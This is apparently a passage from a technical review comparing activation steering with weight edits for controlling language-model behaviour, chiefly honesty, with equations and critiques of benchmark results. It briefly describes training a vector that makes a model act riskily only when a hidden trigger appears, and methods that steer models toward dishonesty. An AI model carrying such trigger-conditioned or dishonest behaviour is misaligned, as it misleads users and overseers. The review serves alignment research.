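These equations fit the measured curves closely, with an R² above 0.95 in most cases, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is weaker support than it looks, because D has three adjustable numbers on each side of zero, which gives the preference curve nine in total, enough to fit many smooth shapes. The researchers also ran a harder test, in which they fitted the curves to training prompts and used them to predict preference on new ones. The average R² was between 0.77 and 0.88 for trained vectors, between 0.45 and 0.85 for LoRA, and between −3.79 and 0.27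 for full edits of one matrix. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than guessing the average every time. The worst failures came from AxBench, which had only eight test prompts per concept. Still, lower scores for the weight edits are expected from the algebra, because the shift they produce depends on the input and can change on new prompts.

A training objective called SPLIT, which the researchers designed from their account, gives the common view better support. It keeps both matched answers likely while widening the gap between them. The researchers applied it to all three forms and used AxBench to give each a combined score out of 2 for concept, instruction following and fluency. On Gemma, the vector scored 1.65, LoRA 1.64 and the full edit 1.62. On Qwen, the scores were 1.65, 1.64 and 1.43. With the same data, layer and objective, the vector did at least as well with a few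 thousand parameters as the other forms did with many times more. However, the concepts were fairly simple, and none of the tasks tested honesty or moral choice.

### Where steering can imitate fine-tuning

Steering can add a vector at several points in a layer, and *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* works out which point best reproduces the effect of fine-tuning. In most recent models, the MLP multiplies its input h by two matrices, combines the results into a list g that is longer than h, and multiplies g by a third matrix, W_d, to get its output.

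Suppose all changes are small enough that their effects are close to linear. A well-chosen change to the MLP's input, h, can then have much the same effect as fine-tuning the first two matrices. But fine-tuning also changes the third matrix, which adds ΔW_d g to the output. Steering only the MLP's input doesn't provide this term, but steering its output can. Steering after the whole block, once the MLP's output has joined the residual stream, can also cover changes to attention. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output made up only 40% to 70% of the block's total output by size, so steering the MLP alone would leave out a good deal of it.

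Steering after the block has a cost, because a steering module placed there sees only the sum of the MLP's output and the rest of the stream. The researchers prove that the best such module misses the desired shift by a relative error of

w₁sin²θ₁ + w₂sin²θ₂ + …

Each w is one component's share of the desired shift, and each θ is the angle between that component and the closest match the module can compute from the sum. If 80% of the shift is recoverable (an angle of zero) and 20% is unrecoverable (90 degrees), the error is 20%. The error stays small when the MLP preserves which inputs are similar to each other.

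The module in this proof is a small trained network, not a steering vector. It takes the activation h as input and adds W₂φ(W₁h), where φ is either a simple nonlinear function or the identity. Without the nonlinearity, it is essentially a LoRA adapter that acts on the residual stream. The researchers also trained a version with one constant vector per layer. The table shows average accuracy on six reasoning and mathematics tests, in points relative to full fine-tuning.

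| Model | LoRA | Input-dependent module | Constant vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.2 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.8 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

The module beat LoRA on the two smallest models with less than a tenth as many trained parameters, but LoRA did better on Qwen. The constant vectors did worse than the module on all three models, by amounts that varied widely between tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Qwen's vectors scored one point below full fine-tuning. On ListOps, which requires working through long nested lists, they scored 11.8 points below it, while the module scored 3.1 points below.

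A constant shift may be enough when the model only has to make better use of what it can already do, but not when each input needs a different computation. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports results consistent with this. Vectors trained by reinforcement learning improved mathematics scores nearly as much as full training did for almost every model and dataset, and LoRA closed most of the remaining gaps. Vectors may work well for honesty, since a model that lies already has the true answer.

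The same framework shows how the two approaches differ. Call the block's input x and the MLP's contribution F(x), so the block returns x + F(x). Editing the MLP's last matrix can change F(x), for instance by halving it to give x + 0.5F(x), but it can't rescale x unless F(x) already contains a copy of x. A module after the block can only act on the sum, for instance by doubling it to 2x + 2F(x). With both, a developer can halve F(x) and then double the sum, which gives 2x + F(x).

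The researchers therefore trained a LoRA adapter and a steering module together. Without a constraint, the two learned nearly the same thing, so the researchers forced their outputs to be perpendicular. The combination was best or joint best in five of nine tests, but never by more than 0.6 points, which is a small gain for a method with a mathematical advantage. Like the earlier tests, these measured ability rather than honesty.

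### Turning weight changes into vectors

If a weight edit has nearly the same effect as adding a vector, it should be possible to train an adapter and then extract the vector from it. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) do this in *First-Order Steering* because adapters combine better than steering vectors usually do.

One method trains a LoRA adapter for each behaviour and adds them all to the model, each with its own strength s. It then calculates how fast the activations at a chosen layer change as each strength rises from zero, which gives one direction per behaviour for each prompt. Averaging these directions over many prompts gives a constant vector for each behaviour. Adding the vectors for several behaviours is supposed to have the same effect as merging their adapters.

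The translation loses something at both steps. The first error comes from treating a curve as a straight line. If K measures how sharply the layer's activations curve as the strengths change, this error is at most

½K‖s‖².

With K fixed, doubling every strength allows four times the error. The second error comes from replacing a different direction for each prompt with their average. If L is the largest distance between any two inputs in the dataset and Q is the fastest rate at which the direction changes with the input, the mean squared error is at most

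L²Q²/2.

The edit uvᵀ from the earlier example illustrates the second bound. Its shifts for the two inputs are (0, 2) and (0, −1), which average to (0, 0.5). Each shift differs from this average by 1.5, so the mean squared error is 2.25. The inputs are 3 apart and Q is 1, which gives a bound of 4.5. The first error is zero here because there is only one matrix. In a real model, it comes from nonlinear steps and from edits in one layer that change the input to edits in the next.

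Kunda and colleagues also designed HeRD-Merging, a way of merging adapters that adds small correction matrices and tunes them partly to reduce both errors. They tested it on every combination of three writing styles: heavy use of analogies, bullet points, and pompous language. Trained classifiers checked whether each requested style appeared, and the table gives the average percentage of cases in which it did.

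| Model | Merged weights | Vectors at one layer | Vectors at all layers | Best other steering method, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 92.4 | 64.7 | 81.2 | 25.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.9 | 42.5 | 35.4 | 39.2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 68.5 | 32.0 | 34.3 | 31.3 |

Across all three models, the single-layer vectors averaged 46.4%, compared with 30.3% for the best other steering method. Almost all of that lead came from Qwen. The competing methods used settings from their original papers, and some of their sample outputs on Mistral are gibberish, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

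The comparison with merged weights matters more for judging whether the two methods are equivalent, because the vectors come from adapters trained on the same data. The merged weights averaged 79.9%, while even vectors at every layer averaged only 50.3%. The gap was modest on Qwen and severe on the other two models. It was largest for analogies on Gemma, where the merged weights succeeded 61.5% of the time and the single-layer vectors 0.5%. A good analogy depends on the question, which may be why adding the same vector for every question almost always failed there, although the vectors did much better at analogies on Qwen.

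### When the two coincide

The equivalence is exact when a researcher adds the same vector at the same point for every token, including the tokens of the prompt. An early example is *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which adds a fixed "truthful" direction, θ, inside selected attention heads. A matrix Q then multiplies each head's output on its way to the residual stream, so adding θ inside the head adds Qθ to the stream. Qθ is the same for every input, so an engineer could store it in the model as a bias instead of intervening each time the model runs. The intervention raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an early chat model, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, which measures accuracy more than honesty.

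Some steering rules that depend on the input can also be written into the weights exactly. *WAQS* (2026) derives its steering direction from a quadratic classifier, whose slope at an activation h has the form Mh + c. Adding η times that slope changes h to (I + ηM)h + ηc, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant. If h is the output of a matrix W, an engineer can make the same change by replacing W with (I + ηM)W and adjusting the bias. Yuan and colleagues' utilitarian dial has a formula of the same form, so it could also be a weight edit if it were applied to the output of a matrix.

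Steering rules with a threshold do not fit this view. Herbster and colleagues' selective methods shift some tokens' activations and leave others unchanged, which no single matrix and bias can do. A permanent weight edit also cannot steer the reply without affecting how the model processes the prompt. Whether the two are equivalent also depends on the architecture. In Gemma 3, a normalisation step comes between the MLP's output and the residual stream, so a constant added before that step is no longer constant after it.

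Trained adapters only approximate steering vectors, but sometimes they do so closely. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained Gemma 3 12B to always pick the risky option, or always the safe one, in invented scenarios that never labelled the options as risky or safe. Such a model often describes itself as risk-seeking or cautious, though it wasn't trained to. The researchers put a rank-64 adapter on one layer and recorded the vectors it added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. These vectors lay almost exactly along one line.

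That does not make the shift constant. The researchers ignored the sign of the similarities, so their measure would count the shifts (0, 2) and (0, −1) in the first table as identical. So they also tested constant vectors directly. In a task where the model had to infer a hidden mathematical function, vectors extracted from the adapter worked at early layers but generalised less well than the adapter and gave more variable results. Vectors trained from scratch matched or beat adapters on the risk task and on the two tasks that required inferring a hidden function or place. The input-dependent part of an adapter therefore seems to add little for behaviour of this kind.

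Wang and colleagues also trained a vector to make the model choose riskily when the prompt contained a trigger and safely otherwise. Although they added the same vector to the last token every time, the model chose correctly on almost all new examples of the same kind. The vector probably changes what later attention heads attend to, so that they pick up the trigger when it is present. This weakens Clark's objection that a vector injects the same offset everywhere, because later layers combine the offset with the rest of the prompt, and its effect on the answer can differ.

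### What the algebra leaves open

Every weight edit is equivalent to an activation addition if the steering method is allowed to compute ΔWx for each token and add it. This is true by definition and has little practical use, since the method needs all of ΔW. The claim is informative only when the added vector is constant or comes from a module much smaller than the edit it imitates.

This view also leaves open how to find a good direction. In *Why Steering Works*, Gemma scored 50% on the psychopathy test without steering. A vector computed as a difference of means raised this to 53%, vectors trained by gradient descent reached 97% to 99%, and LoRA reached 99% or 100%. On Qwen, the mean-difference vector scored 55% and trained vectors 88% to 98%. The two kinds of vector differed far more from each other than trained vectors did from LoRA. The mean-difference vector did better on power-seeking,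 where it produced more than half the shift that trained vectors did. If a trained adapter beats a mean-difference vector, the comparison may therefore show only that training helps.

The number of trained parameters raises a similar problem. A larger edit can express more, but it can also fit incidental features of the training examples, and we can't tell from the formula which will happen. Comparing interventions of matched capacity is one way to separate the effect of an intervention's size from the effect of where it is applied.

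A shared formula also does not settle which method is more convenient. Ostermann and colleagues recommend weight changes for behaviour that should be permanent and apply everywhere, and steering for changes that are temporary or depend on context. They rate methods on eight criteria, based on earlier studies, and describe the ratings as indicative. They rate steering above LoRA on specificity, meaning it disturbs other behaviour less, and LoRA above steering on combining several changes. They rate both as reversible, so reversibility distinguishes steering from full fine-tuning but not from LoRA, whose adapter can be removed.

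For people who design steering methods, the equivalence is mostly useful for translating between weight edits and activation additions. Kunda and colleagues go from weights to vectors. Steer2Edit turns steering vectors into weight edits, while Clark's AntiPaSTO uses the model's own activations to train an edit.

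## Weight edits trained on the model's own activations

A steering vector has to be added every time the model runs. Ordinary training avoids this but relies on example answers, and a model can learn to imitate those answers without becoming more honest elsewhere. Several methods try to avoid both problems by using the model's activations to determine the edit, then storing it in the weights.

### Training a vector into the weights

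In *Representation Tuning*, Ackerman (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-13b-chat to align its activations with honesty vectors. The vectors came from true-or-false questions answered correctly under an honest persona and incorrectly under a dishonest one. Fine-tuning adjusted two matrices in the attention blocks to bring activations in layers 11 to 17 closer to the vectors' direction. For an activation whose cosine similarity to the vector is c, the loss is 0.5 × (1 − c)/2, which ranges from zero when the two point the same way to 0.5 when they point in opposite directions. A second, weaker loss trained the model to give the right answer, which kept its text from degenerating.

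Ackerman compared the tuned model with ordinary steering and with a model fine-tuned on the right answers alone. One test used 21 prompts that gave the model a reason to lie, such as one about a travel agent on commission whose customer asks about complaints at a resort. Two language models compared each method's reply with the original model's and judged which was more honest. They preferred the tuned model's reply in 71% to 76% of cases, the steered model's in 52% to 62%, and the answer-trained model's in 33% to 38%, with many ties.

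The tuned model also beat steering head to head on 41 prompts, winning 51% to 54% of the time against 27% for steering, but the difference could be chance in so small a sample. Its lead over the answer-trained model was statistically significant, so the activations seem to have been a better training signal than the answers, though the evidence comes from one older model.

Yang et al. (2026), in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, later used a steering-based training method to make models invent fewer facts. They report that it also worked in unfamiliar domains. It worked on mixture-of-experts models too, which use only part of the network for each token.

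### Turning one vector into many small edits

In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) calculate the edit with a formula instead of training it. They argue that a few attention heads and MLP units control most behaviours, so a vector added to the whole residual stream also disturbs parts unrelated to the behaviour.

For a head or unit with output matrix W, let v be the steering vector for that layer, scaled to length 1. The edit is

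ΔW = λvkᵀ, with k = Wᵀv / ‖Wᵀv‖.

This is a rank-one edit of strength λ, and this choice of k has a simple effect. Before the edit, the component's output along v for an input h is v·Wh. Afterwards it is

(1 + λ/‖Wᵀv‖)(v·Wh).

Each edit therefore scales what the component already writes along the steering direction. With a multiplier of 1.5, a head that wrote 2 units towards truthfulness on one input and 1 unit away from it on another now writes 3 units towards it and 1.5 units away. Adding a vector of one unit each time would push towards truthfulness on both inputs.

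The strength depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's average output:

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρβ, 0) / (ρ(1 − β)).

ρ limits the total amount of editing, and a larger β leaves more components unedited. With ρ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, a component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1.5, one with g = −0.3 gets λ = −0.5, and one with g = 0.1 gets no edit. For truthfulness, most of the editing was in a few attention heads. In Gemma-2-2B, the edits mostly turned components down.

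Sun and colleagues measured truthfulness by whether a model gave a higher probability to the true answer than to a tempting false one on TruthfulQA. Steer2Edit raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 40.3% to 53.1%, while the model's average score on tests of common sense, coding and mathematics fell from 65.8 to 62.7. For comparison, they ran three activation-steering methods at a range of strengths, which is fairer than using a single setting. At the same general performance, Steer2Edit was on average 9.8% more truthful than the best of the three methods.

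The intended edit raised Llama's truthfulness score to 53.1%, only a little above the roughly 50% expected from a model with no preference between the two answers. The unedited Llama scored below that level, so an edit could raise its score just by weakening its preferences. In one ablation, editing every component raised the truthfulness score further, to 57.95%, but left Llama with a general score of zero. The intended edit clearly did not break the model in this way.

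The result also depended somewhat on which language model labelled the data. Sun and colleagues had one model sort Llama's answers into truthful and false before computing the vectors, then repeated the process with a second model. The two models gave the same label to 84% of the answers. With the second model's labels, truthfulness reached only 50.6%, but the general score did not fall.

It is unclear how much of the advantage comes from editing weights. Scaling the same components by the same amounts while the model runs would produce identical output. Sun and colleagues compared their method with two others that steer individual heads or units, and theirs had the highest refusal rate on harmful requests. But each method chose its own components, so, as they acknowledge, the comparison can't show whether their method chose better components or changed them in a better way.

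### Prompts that stop before the answer

Both methods start from a mean-difference vector. Clark objects that pushing activations along this vector may not change what the model does, even though the vector shows how honest and dishonest activations differ. AntiPaSTO, which Clark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, instead uses gradient descent to search for a weight change that can move the activations in either direction.

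The training data are 800 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt tells the model that it is honest and the other that it is dishonest. The rest of the text, such as a question about the capital of France, is the same. Both prompts stop before the model answers. The activations at the last token are about 95% the same, yet the first prompt would lead to "Paris" and the second perhaps to "Berlin". Clark reasons that the remaining difference must contain whatever determines which answer the model gives.

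That is a simplifying assumption, as Clark says, because later tokens can also attend directly to the word "dishonest" earlier in the prompt. But stopping early has the benefit that nobody has to write or grade answers, so the model can't learn to imitate the ones a grader prefers. The only human input is the choice of two contrasting words and a template.

### Rotating what a matrix reads

AntiPaSTO edits the matrices that write to the residual stream, using a standard way of splitting a matrix into three parts, the singular value decomposition:

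W = USVᵀ.

Vᵀ measures how much of the input lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. S multiplies each measurement by a fixed number, and U turns the results into output directions. Clark selects 128 of these directions in each matrix, favouring those with large multipliers along which the training prompts vary most, and freezes the rest. The selected part becomes

U(S + αΔS)R(α)Vᵀ,

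where α is the steering coefficient. Training learns a rotation R, which mixes the measurements before S scales them, and a small change ΔS to the multipliers. The edited matrix therefore reads its input differently but still writes to the same output directions. At α = 0 it is the original matrix.

A coefficient of −1 undoes the rotation that +1 applies, but the two coefficients don't necessarily have opposite effects. Suppose U and V change nothing and S triples the first number and leaves the second unchanged, so an input of (1, 0) gives (3, 0).

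| Rotation | Output at +1 | Output at −1 | Shift at +1 | Shift at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 37° | (2.4, 0.6) | (2.4, −0.6) | (−0.6, 0.6) | (−0.6, −0.6) |
| About 6° | (2.985, 0.1) | (2.985, −0.1) | (−0.015, 0.1) | (−0.015, −0.1) |

The two shifts are at right angles after the large rotation and almost opposite after the small one. Clark caps the rotation to keep them nearly opposite, but the paper gives the cap as 60° in one place and 90° in another. Neither is small, so keeping the shifts nearly opposite depends mostly on the training objective.

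### The anti-parallel loss

Let d be the honest activation minus the dishonest one in the unsteered model. Clark computes the same difference at α = +1 and at α = −1, and subtracts d from each to get two shifts, δ₊ and δ₋. The main term of the loss is

cos(δ₊, d) × cos(δ₋, d).

If d is (2, 0) and steering changes it to (3, 0) at +1 and (1, 0) at −1, the shifts are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The first points along d and the second against it, so the product is −1, the lowest possible value. If both coefficients made the difference larger, the product would be +1.

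A constant steering vector can't lower this loss at the layer where it is added. It moves the honest and dishonest activations by the same amount, so it cancels out of their difference, and both shifts are zero. The loss therefore selects for edits whose effect depends on the input, which is what Clark wants from a weight edit.

But the loss trains the model to react more or less strongly to being told that it is honest or dishonest, which is slightly different from training honesty. It doesn't require any change when the prompt contains no such instruction, so testing the edit on plain dilemmas shows whether it generalises. The loss is the same if +1 and −1 swap roles, so Clark uses a small validation set after training to find out which sign means honest. The method therefore needs a few labelled examples.

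Clark multiplies the product by the share of the shifts that lies along eight chosen directions. Without this, training could improve the score by inflating directions the model doesn't use. The eight directions distinguish honest from dishonest prompts, can be changed by the edited matrices, and overlap with information that the middle layers write but the output does not use. Fisher weighting then gives more weight to directions where steering has a large effect compared with the variation between prompts.

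Two constraints keep the edited model usable. The first, on coherence, limits how far steering can change the probabilities for the next token. If H is the entropy of the unsteered model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, steering can move up to

0.3√(H + 0.1)

of the total probability without a penalty. That allows about 9.5% where the model is certain and 31% where H is 1. Beyond the limit the penalty rises steeply. Clark shows that the chance of a steered reply differing from the unsteered one is at most the sum of these allowances over its tokens. At 9.5% per token, the sum passes 100% at the eleventh token, so for replies of ordinary length the guarantee is empty.

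The ordering constraint requires one coefficient to raise the model's preference for the honest text over the dishonest text above its unsteered level, and the other to lower it below that level. This preference is the difference in log-probability between the two texts. Without the constraint, steering might make the model more confident in its existing answer at both settings. Neither constraint adds to the loss while the model satisfies it.

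### Which parts matter

Clark switches off the ordering constraint for the first half of training, because it makes training unstable before the adapter has learned a useful rotation. Turning it on from the start lowered the method's score on moral dilemmas, Steering F1, from about 15 to below 1. Fisher weighting added 7.2 points and reduced the range across random seeds (the random starting points for training) from 22.7 to 4.7.

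Learning the rotation also mattered. An approach that used the matrix's own directions untrained did 89% worse, and one that trained only the multipliers helped somewhat.

These figures are hard to compare. The full method scores 21.4 in the main set of ablations but 31.2 in the headline result on the same benchmark. The effect of the warm-up is too large to be noise, but a difference of about 7 points might be noise, because the standard deviation between seeds is typically 5 to 7.

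Clark also tried to train the two-way control with LoRA and five related kinds of adapter, at several ranks and learning rates, and all of them failed. Some learned nothing, and others lowered the loss without steering the model. These failures suggest that LoRA does not work well with this loss. Clark's conclusion that working in weight space is the fundamental problem is too broad, because AntiPaSTO also changes weights, and Baines and colleagues' LoRA adapters for personality traits could be reversed by changing their sign. The failures also don't prove that the singular-vector basis is necessary, and Clark says that a simpler adapter might work.

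### Steering F1

Clark tested AntiPaSTO on *DailyDilemmas*, the set of everyday dilemmas labelled with the values at stake, by comparing the model's probabilities for Yes and No. Existing measures did not distinguish an edit that changes only answers about honesty from one that changes answers about everything, so Clark devised a score called Steering F1.

The score uses two kinds of question. On honesty questions, a flip can go the right way or the wrong way. Control questions, about mathematics or arbitrary preferences such as a favourite colour, should not flip at all. Wrong flips cancel right ones:

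net = right flips − wrong flips, or zero if that is negative

precision = net / (net + control flips)

recall = net / number of honesty questions

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a method is tested on 100 honesty questions and produces 20 right flips, 5 wrong flips and 10 control flips. The net is 15. Precision is 15/25, or 0.6; recall is 15/100, or 0.15; and F1 is 0.24. Clark multiplies F1 by 100, which gives 24.

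A method can flip many control answers, which it should leave alone, and still keep most of its score. The formula simplifies to twice the net divided by the sum of the number of honesty questions, the net and the number of control flips. In the example, that is 30/125, or 24. With no control flips the score would be 26, and with 50 it would be 18.

The published scores include two further adjustments. Each flip counts for more if the unsteered model was confident, so readers can't recompute the scores from the raw flip rates. Clark also takes the lower "probability mass" from the two ends of the steering range, divides it by a reference value, and multiplies F1 by the square of the result.

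The text and the results seem to define this mass differently. The text defines it as the total probability that steering moves, and the notes on the results describe a low value as a weak effect. By that definition, activation addition should have a mass near zero on Gemma-3-1B, where it flipped no answers, but its reported mass is 0.99. The reported values make more sense if the mass is the total probability that the model gives to Yes and No together, much like the utility measure in *Why Steering Works*.

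The first definition favours strong interventions, while the second penalises those that stop the model from answering. Suppose the model gives Yes and No a combined probability of 0.90 before steering and 0.72 after. The ratio is 0.8, so the second definition multiplies the score by 0.8 squared, or 0.64, and the score in the example falls from 24 to about 15. AntiPaSTO's mass of 0.95 on Gemma-3-1B would lower its score by about a tenth if the reference is close to 1.

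### Results on moral dilemmas

On Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google, AntiPaSTO scored 31.2. Engineered prompts scored 13.0, simple prompts telling the model to be honest or dishonest scored 4.5, and activation addition scored 0.0. The paper's abstract reports a score 6.9 times that of prompting, but this refers to the simple prompts, and AntiPaSTO's score was 2.4 times that of the engineered ones.

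AntiPaSTO flipped the model's answers to 29.9% of the honesty questions the right way and 1.9% the wrong way, compared with 10.0% and 1.3% for simple prompts. The training prompts contained no moral dilemmas, so these flips are good evidence that the edit generalizes beyond the sentences used to build it.

The table also gives Steering F1 for the other models and the percentage of control questions that flipped. For the three models marked with an asterisk, Clark reports the best result from an informal search over settings.

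| Model | AntiPaSTO | Simple prompts | Activation addition | Control flips, AntiPaSTO | Control flips, prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 38.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 31.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 47.0 | 13.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 53.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B* | 43.9 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 20.3 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 19.2 | 73.3 |
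| Qwen3-14B* | 25.7 | 8.3 | 0.7 | 45.3 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B* | 9.4 | 19.9 | 0.4 | 50.6 | 34.2 |

AntiPaSTO beat simple prompting on seven of the eight models. It also did well on values other than honesty; Clark reports that it won on five of the six value axes tested.

### Was activation addition strong enough?

On Gemma-3-1B, activation addition flipped 0.0% of honesty questions in either direction and 0.0% of control questions, as one would expect if the vector was too weak. A vector that pushed the model the wrong way would have produced wrong flips, and one that was far too strong would probably have disrupted the answers.

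The choice of coefficients makes this more likely. Clark evaluates steering at −1 and +1. AntiPaSTO learns during training how large a change these coefficients should make, but the scale of a mean-difference vector is not learned. Herbster and colleagues searched for the best steering strengths and ended up with very large ones.

Clark's explanation is that averaging finds directions that separate honest from dishonest activations but don't control the behaviour. This could be true, and it fits the poor results of mean-difference vectors on some tasks in *Why Steering Works*. But the zero on Gemma could also mean that the steering was too weak. Increasing the strength until the answers began to break down would distinguish the two explanations.

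The result on Qwen3-4B is also evidence against a general failure of activation addition. The vector flipped 12.0% of honesty questions the right way and 1.5% the wrong way. It flipped 11.1% of control questions, compared with 19.2% for AntiPaSTO. It scored 6.1, more than twice as much as simple prompts, although the paper's text puts activation addition below 0.9. AntiPaSTO's lead of 3.2 points on this model is smaller than the usual variation between seeds. Clark's later comparison of weight and activation steering is more informative.

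### Flips on questions about colours and sums

Clark included the control questions because honesty steering should not change a model's favourite colour, and writes that an intervention that does so is too broad. By that standard, the edit to Gemma-3-1B was much too broad. It flipped the answers to 47.0% of the control questions, a higher rate than for the honesty questions, while simple prompts flipped 13.4%.

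AntiPaSTO sometimes flips fewer answers to control questions than simple prompts do. On Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, it flipped less than a fifth of them, while simple prompts flipped over half. But on the models where its Steering F1 was above 25, AntiPaSTO flipped between a fifth and two-thirds. These flips are less serious than wrong answers to clear moral questions, because an answer can flip easily when the model has no strong preference. Still, they show that a high Steering F1 isn't evidence of a precise edit.

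A run on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, suggests the same. Clark chose it as a clean example of steering a model that resists prompting. The scores are the log-ratios described earlier, signed so that a higher score means the model favours the labelled answer more.

| Type of question | AntiPaSTO at −1 | At 0 | At +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Arbitrary preference | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
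| Mathematics | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The edit moved the honesty score in both directions, as intended, whereas prompts to be honest and to be dishonest both lowered it from 0.3 to −0.4. Clark takes this as evidence that steering inside the network can overcome a model's resistance to playing a dishonest character. But little of the edit's effect was specific to honesty. At +1, the mathematics score rose as much as the honesty score, and the score for arbitrary preferences rose twice as much.

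One worked example from the same model is weaker still. Someone is late for work after a party and considers telling the boss a white lie. The scores were 1.125 when steering towards honesty, 0.625 without steering and 1.000 when steering towards dishonesty, although Clark describes them as changing smoothly and in order across the coefficients. Both directions made the model favour the lie more, and it chose the lie every time. A simple prompt to be honest did better, lowering the score from 1.125 to 0.125, though the model still chose to lie. Clark notes that the effects are subtler in this example than in the overall results.

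### Seeds, large models and Llama

The headline score of 31.2 is an average over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 5.3. Clark regards this variation as an engineering problem, because the starting point determines whether training finds a good solution. In about 500 runs, steering was often easier in one direction than in the other, but the easier direction was the same across seeds for only 8% of questions. Clark infers that most resistance to steering comes from unlucky starting points, not from a fixed order of values in the model. The Qwen3 models were an exception, as they were consistently easier to steer towards dishonesty.

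If that is right, better initialisation should help. In the meantime, a developer can train several times and keep the best edit. But choosing the best edit requires a reliable test of honesty, which needs labelled examples, and avoiding such labels was one of the main reasons for using the method.

The same issue affects the results on large models. Most random starts failed on models above 4 billion parameters, and the scores for the 12- and 14-billion-parameter models are the best that Clark found. Clark ran no comparable search for simple prompts, so the lead over prompting on Gemma-3-12B, 43.9 to 17.2, is probably inflated. The size of the lead on Qwen3-14B is also uncertain, since the paper gives the prompting score as 0.0 in one place and 8.3 in another.

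Even with the search, AntiPaSTO's best score on Llama-3.1-8B was 9.4, less than half the 19.9 that simple prompts achieved. Clark argues that model size can't be the reason, because the method worked on the larger Gemma model, and suggests that architecture, training data or later training might explain the low score. None of these explanations has been tested on Llama.

Clark also looked at later training in the OLMo models, whose developers publish a version from each stage. AntiPaSTO's score fell from 1.8 to 0.3 along the branch that included safety training, and was 6.4 at the end of the branch trained for reasoning. Clark suggests that safety training makes models harder to steer. But these scores are all low, and they differ by no more than the usual variation between seeds. On the first version of the safety branch, simple prompts scored 10.8, compared with AntiPaSTO's 1.8.

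AntiPaSTO is also much more complicated than adding a vector. Each value needs its own adapter, which takes about an hour to train for a 4-billion-parameter model on a single A100, a data-centre processor, while computing a mean-difference vector takes seconds. Clark acknowledges this drawback but points out that full fine-tuning takes hours or days, and expects that some of the method's components could be removed.

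## Whether honesty gains carry over to unfamiliar prompts

An hour of training would be worthwhile if the resulting edit kept a model honest in situations its developer never thought of. Clark's argument implies that weight edits should do this better than vectors, because an edit's effect can vary with the input. But vectors might do better, because a vector has so few numbers that it can hardly memorise its training examples. Most of the relevant experiments tested only one of the two approaches.

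### One vector, opposite effects

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive activation addition on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and found it much less reliable than its average results suggested.

Each question has two answers, one of which shows a trait, such as flattering the user or accepting correction. The researchers built a mean-difference vector from the activations at the two answers and added it at the last token of new questions, using seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. At each coefficient they measured how strongly the model favoured the trait answer, using the same kind of log-ratio that Clark uses for Yes and No. They fitted a line through the scores and called its slope the steerability.

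The table shows three invented questions at three of the coefficients.

| Question | Score at −1 | Score at 0 | Score at +1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The slope is negative on the third question, meaning the vector pushed the model the wrong way, even though the average slope of 0.83 looks good. Tan and colleagues found negative slopes for every behaviour they tested, and for several behaviours almost half the questions had them. An honesty vector with this problem would make a model lie more on some prompts, and an average score on MASK could hide it.

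Some of the variation came from the answer labels. The researchers had balanced the training questions so that A and B marked the trait answer equally often. Even so, many vectors worked much better when the trait answer had a particular letter, which differed between behaviours. Where the answers were Yes and No, most vectors steered the model more easily towards Yes. Correcting for a model's usual preference for a letter doesn't help, because that preference affects where the model starts, not how far the vector moves it. For many behaviours, most of the variation remained unexplained.

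Answer labels may be less of a problem for newer methods. Herbster and colleagues average activations over whole replies, so no answer letter can get into their vector. Tan and colleagues also used older models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, and added the vector only at the last token. Weight edits can have the opposite of the intended effect too, as Clark's edit to Gemma-3-1B did on a few honesty questions.

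To test vectors on unfamiliar prompts, Tan and colleagues built them from plain questions, then applied them to questions with an added instruction to show or avoid the trait. They divided each vector's slope on these prompts by the slope of a vector built with the instruction included. Slopes of 0.6 and 0.8, for example, give a ratio of 0.75. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked on the changed ones, but less well on average, especially on Qwen.

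The steering vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback for honesty steering, since a developer most needs the vector when a prompt has made the model behave differently from usual. The prompt changes were also mild because the questions stayed the same, whereas moving from a customer-service scenario to a game of deception is a much bigger change.

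### Predicting failure from the training activations

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the activations used to build the vectors. Across 36 sets of two-choice questions on Llama 2-7B-Chat, two geometric measures predicted which behaviours could be steered reliably.

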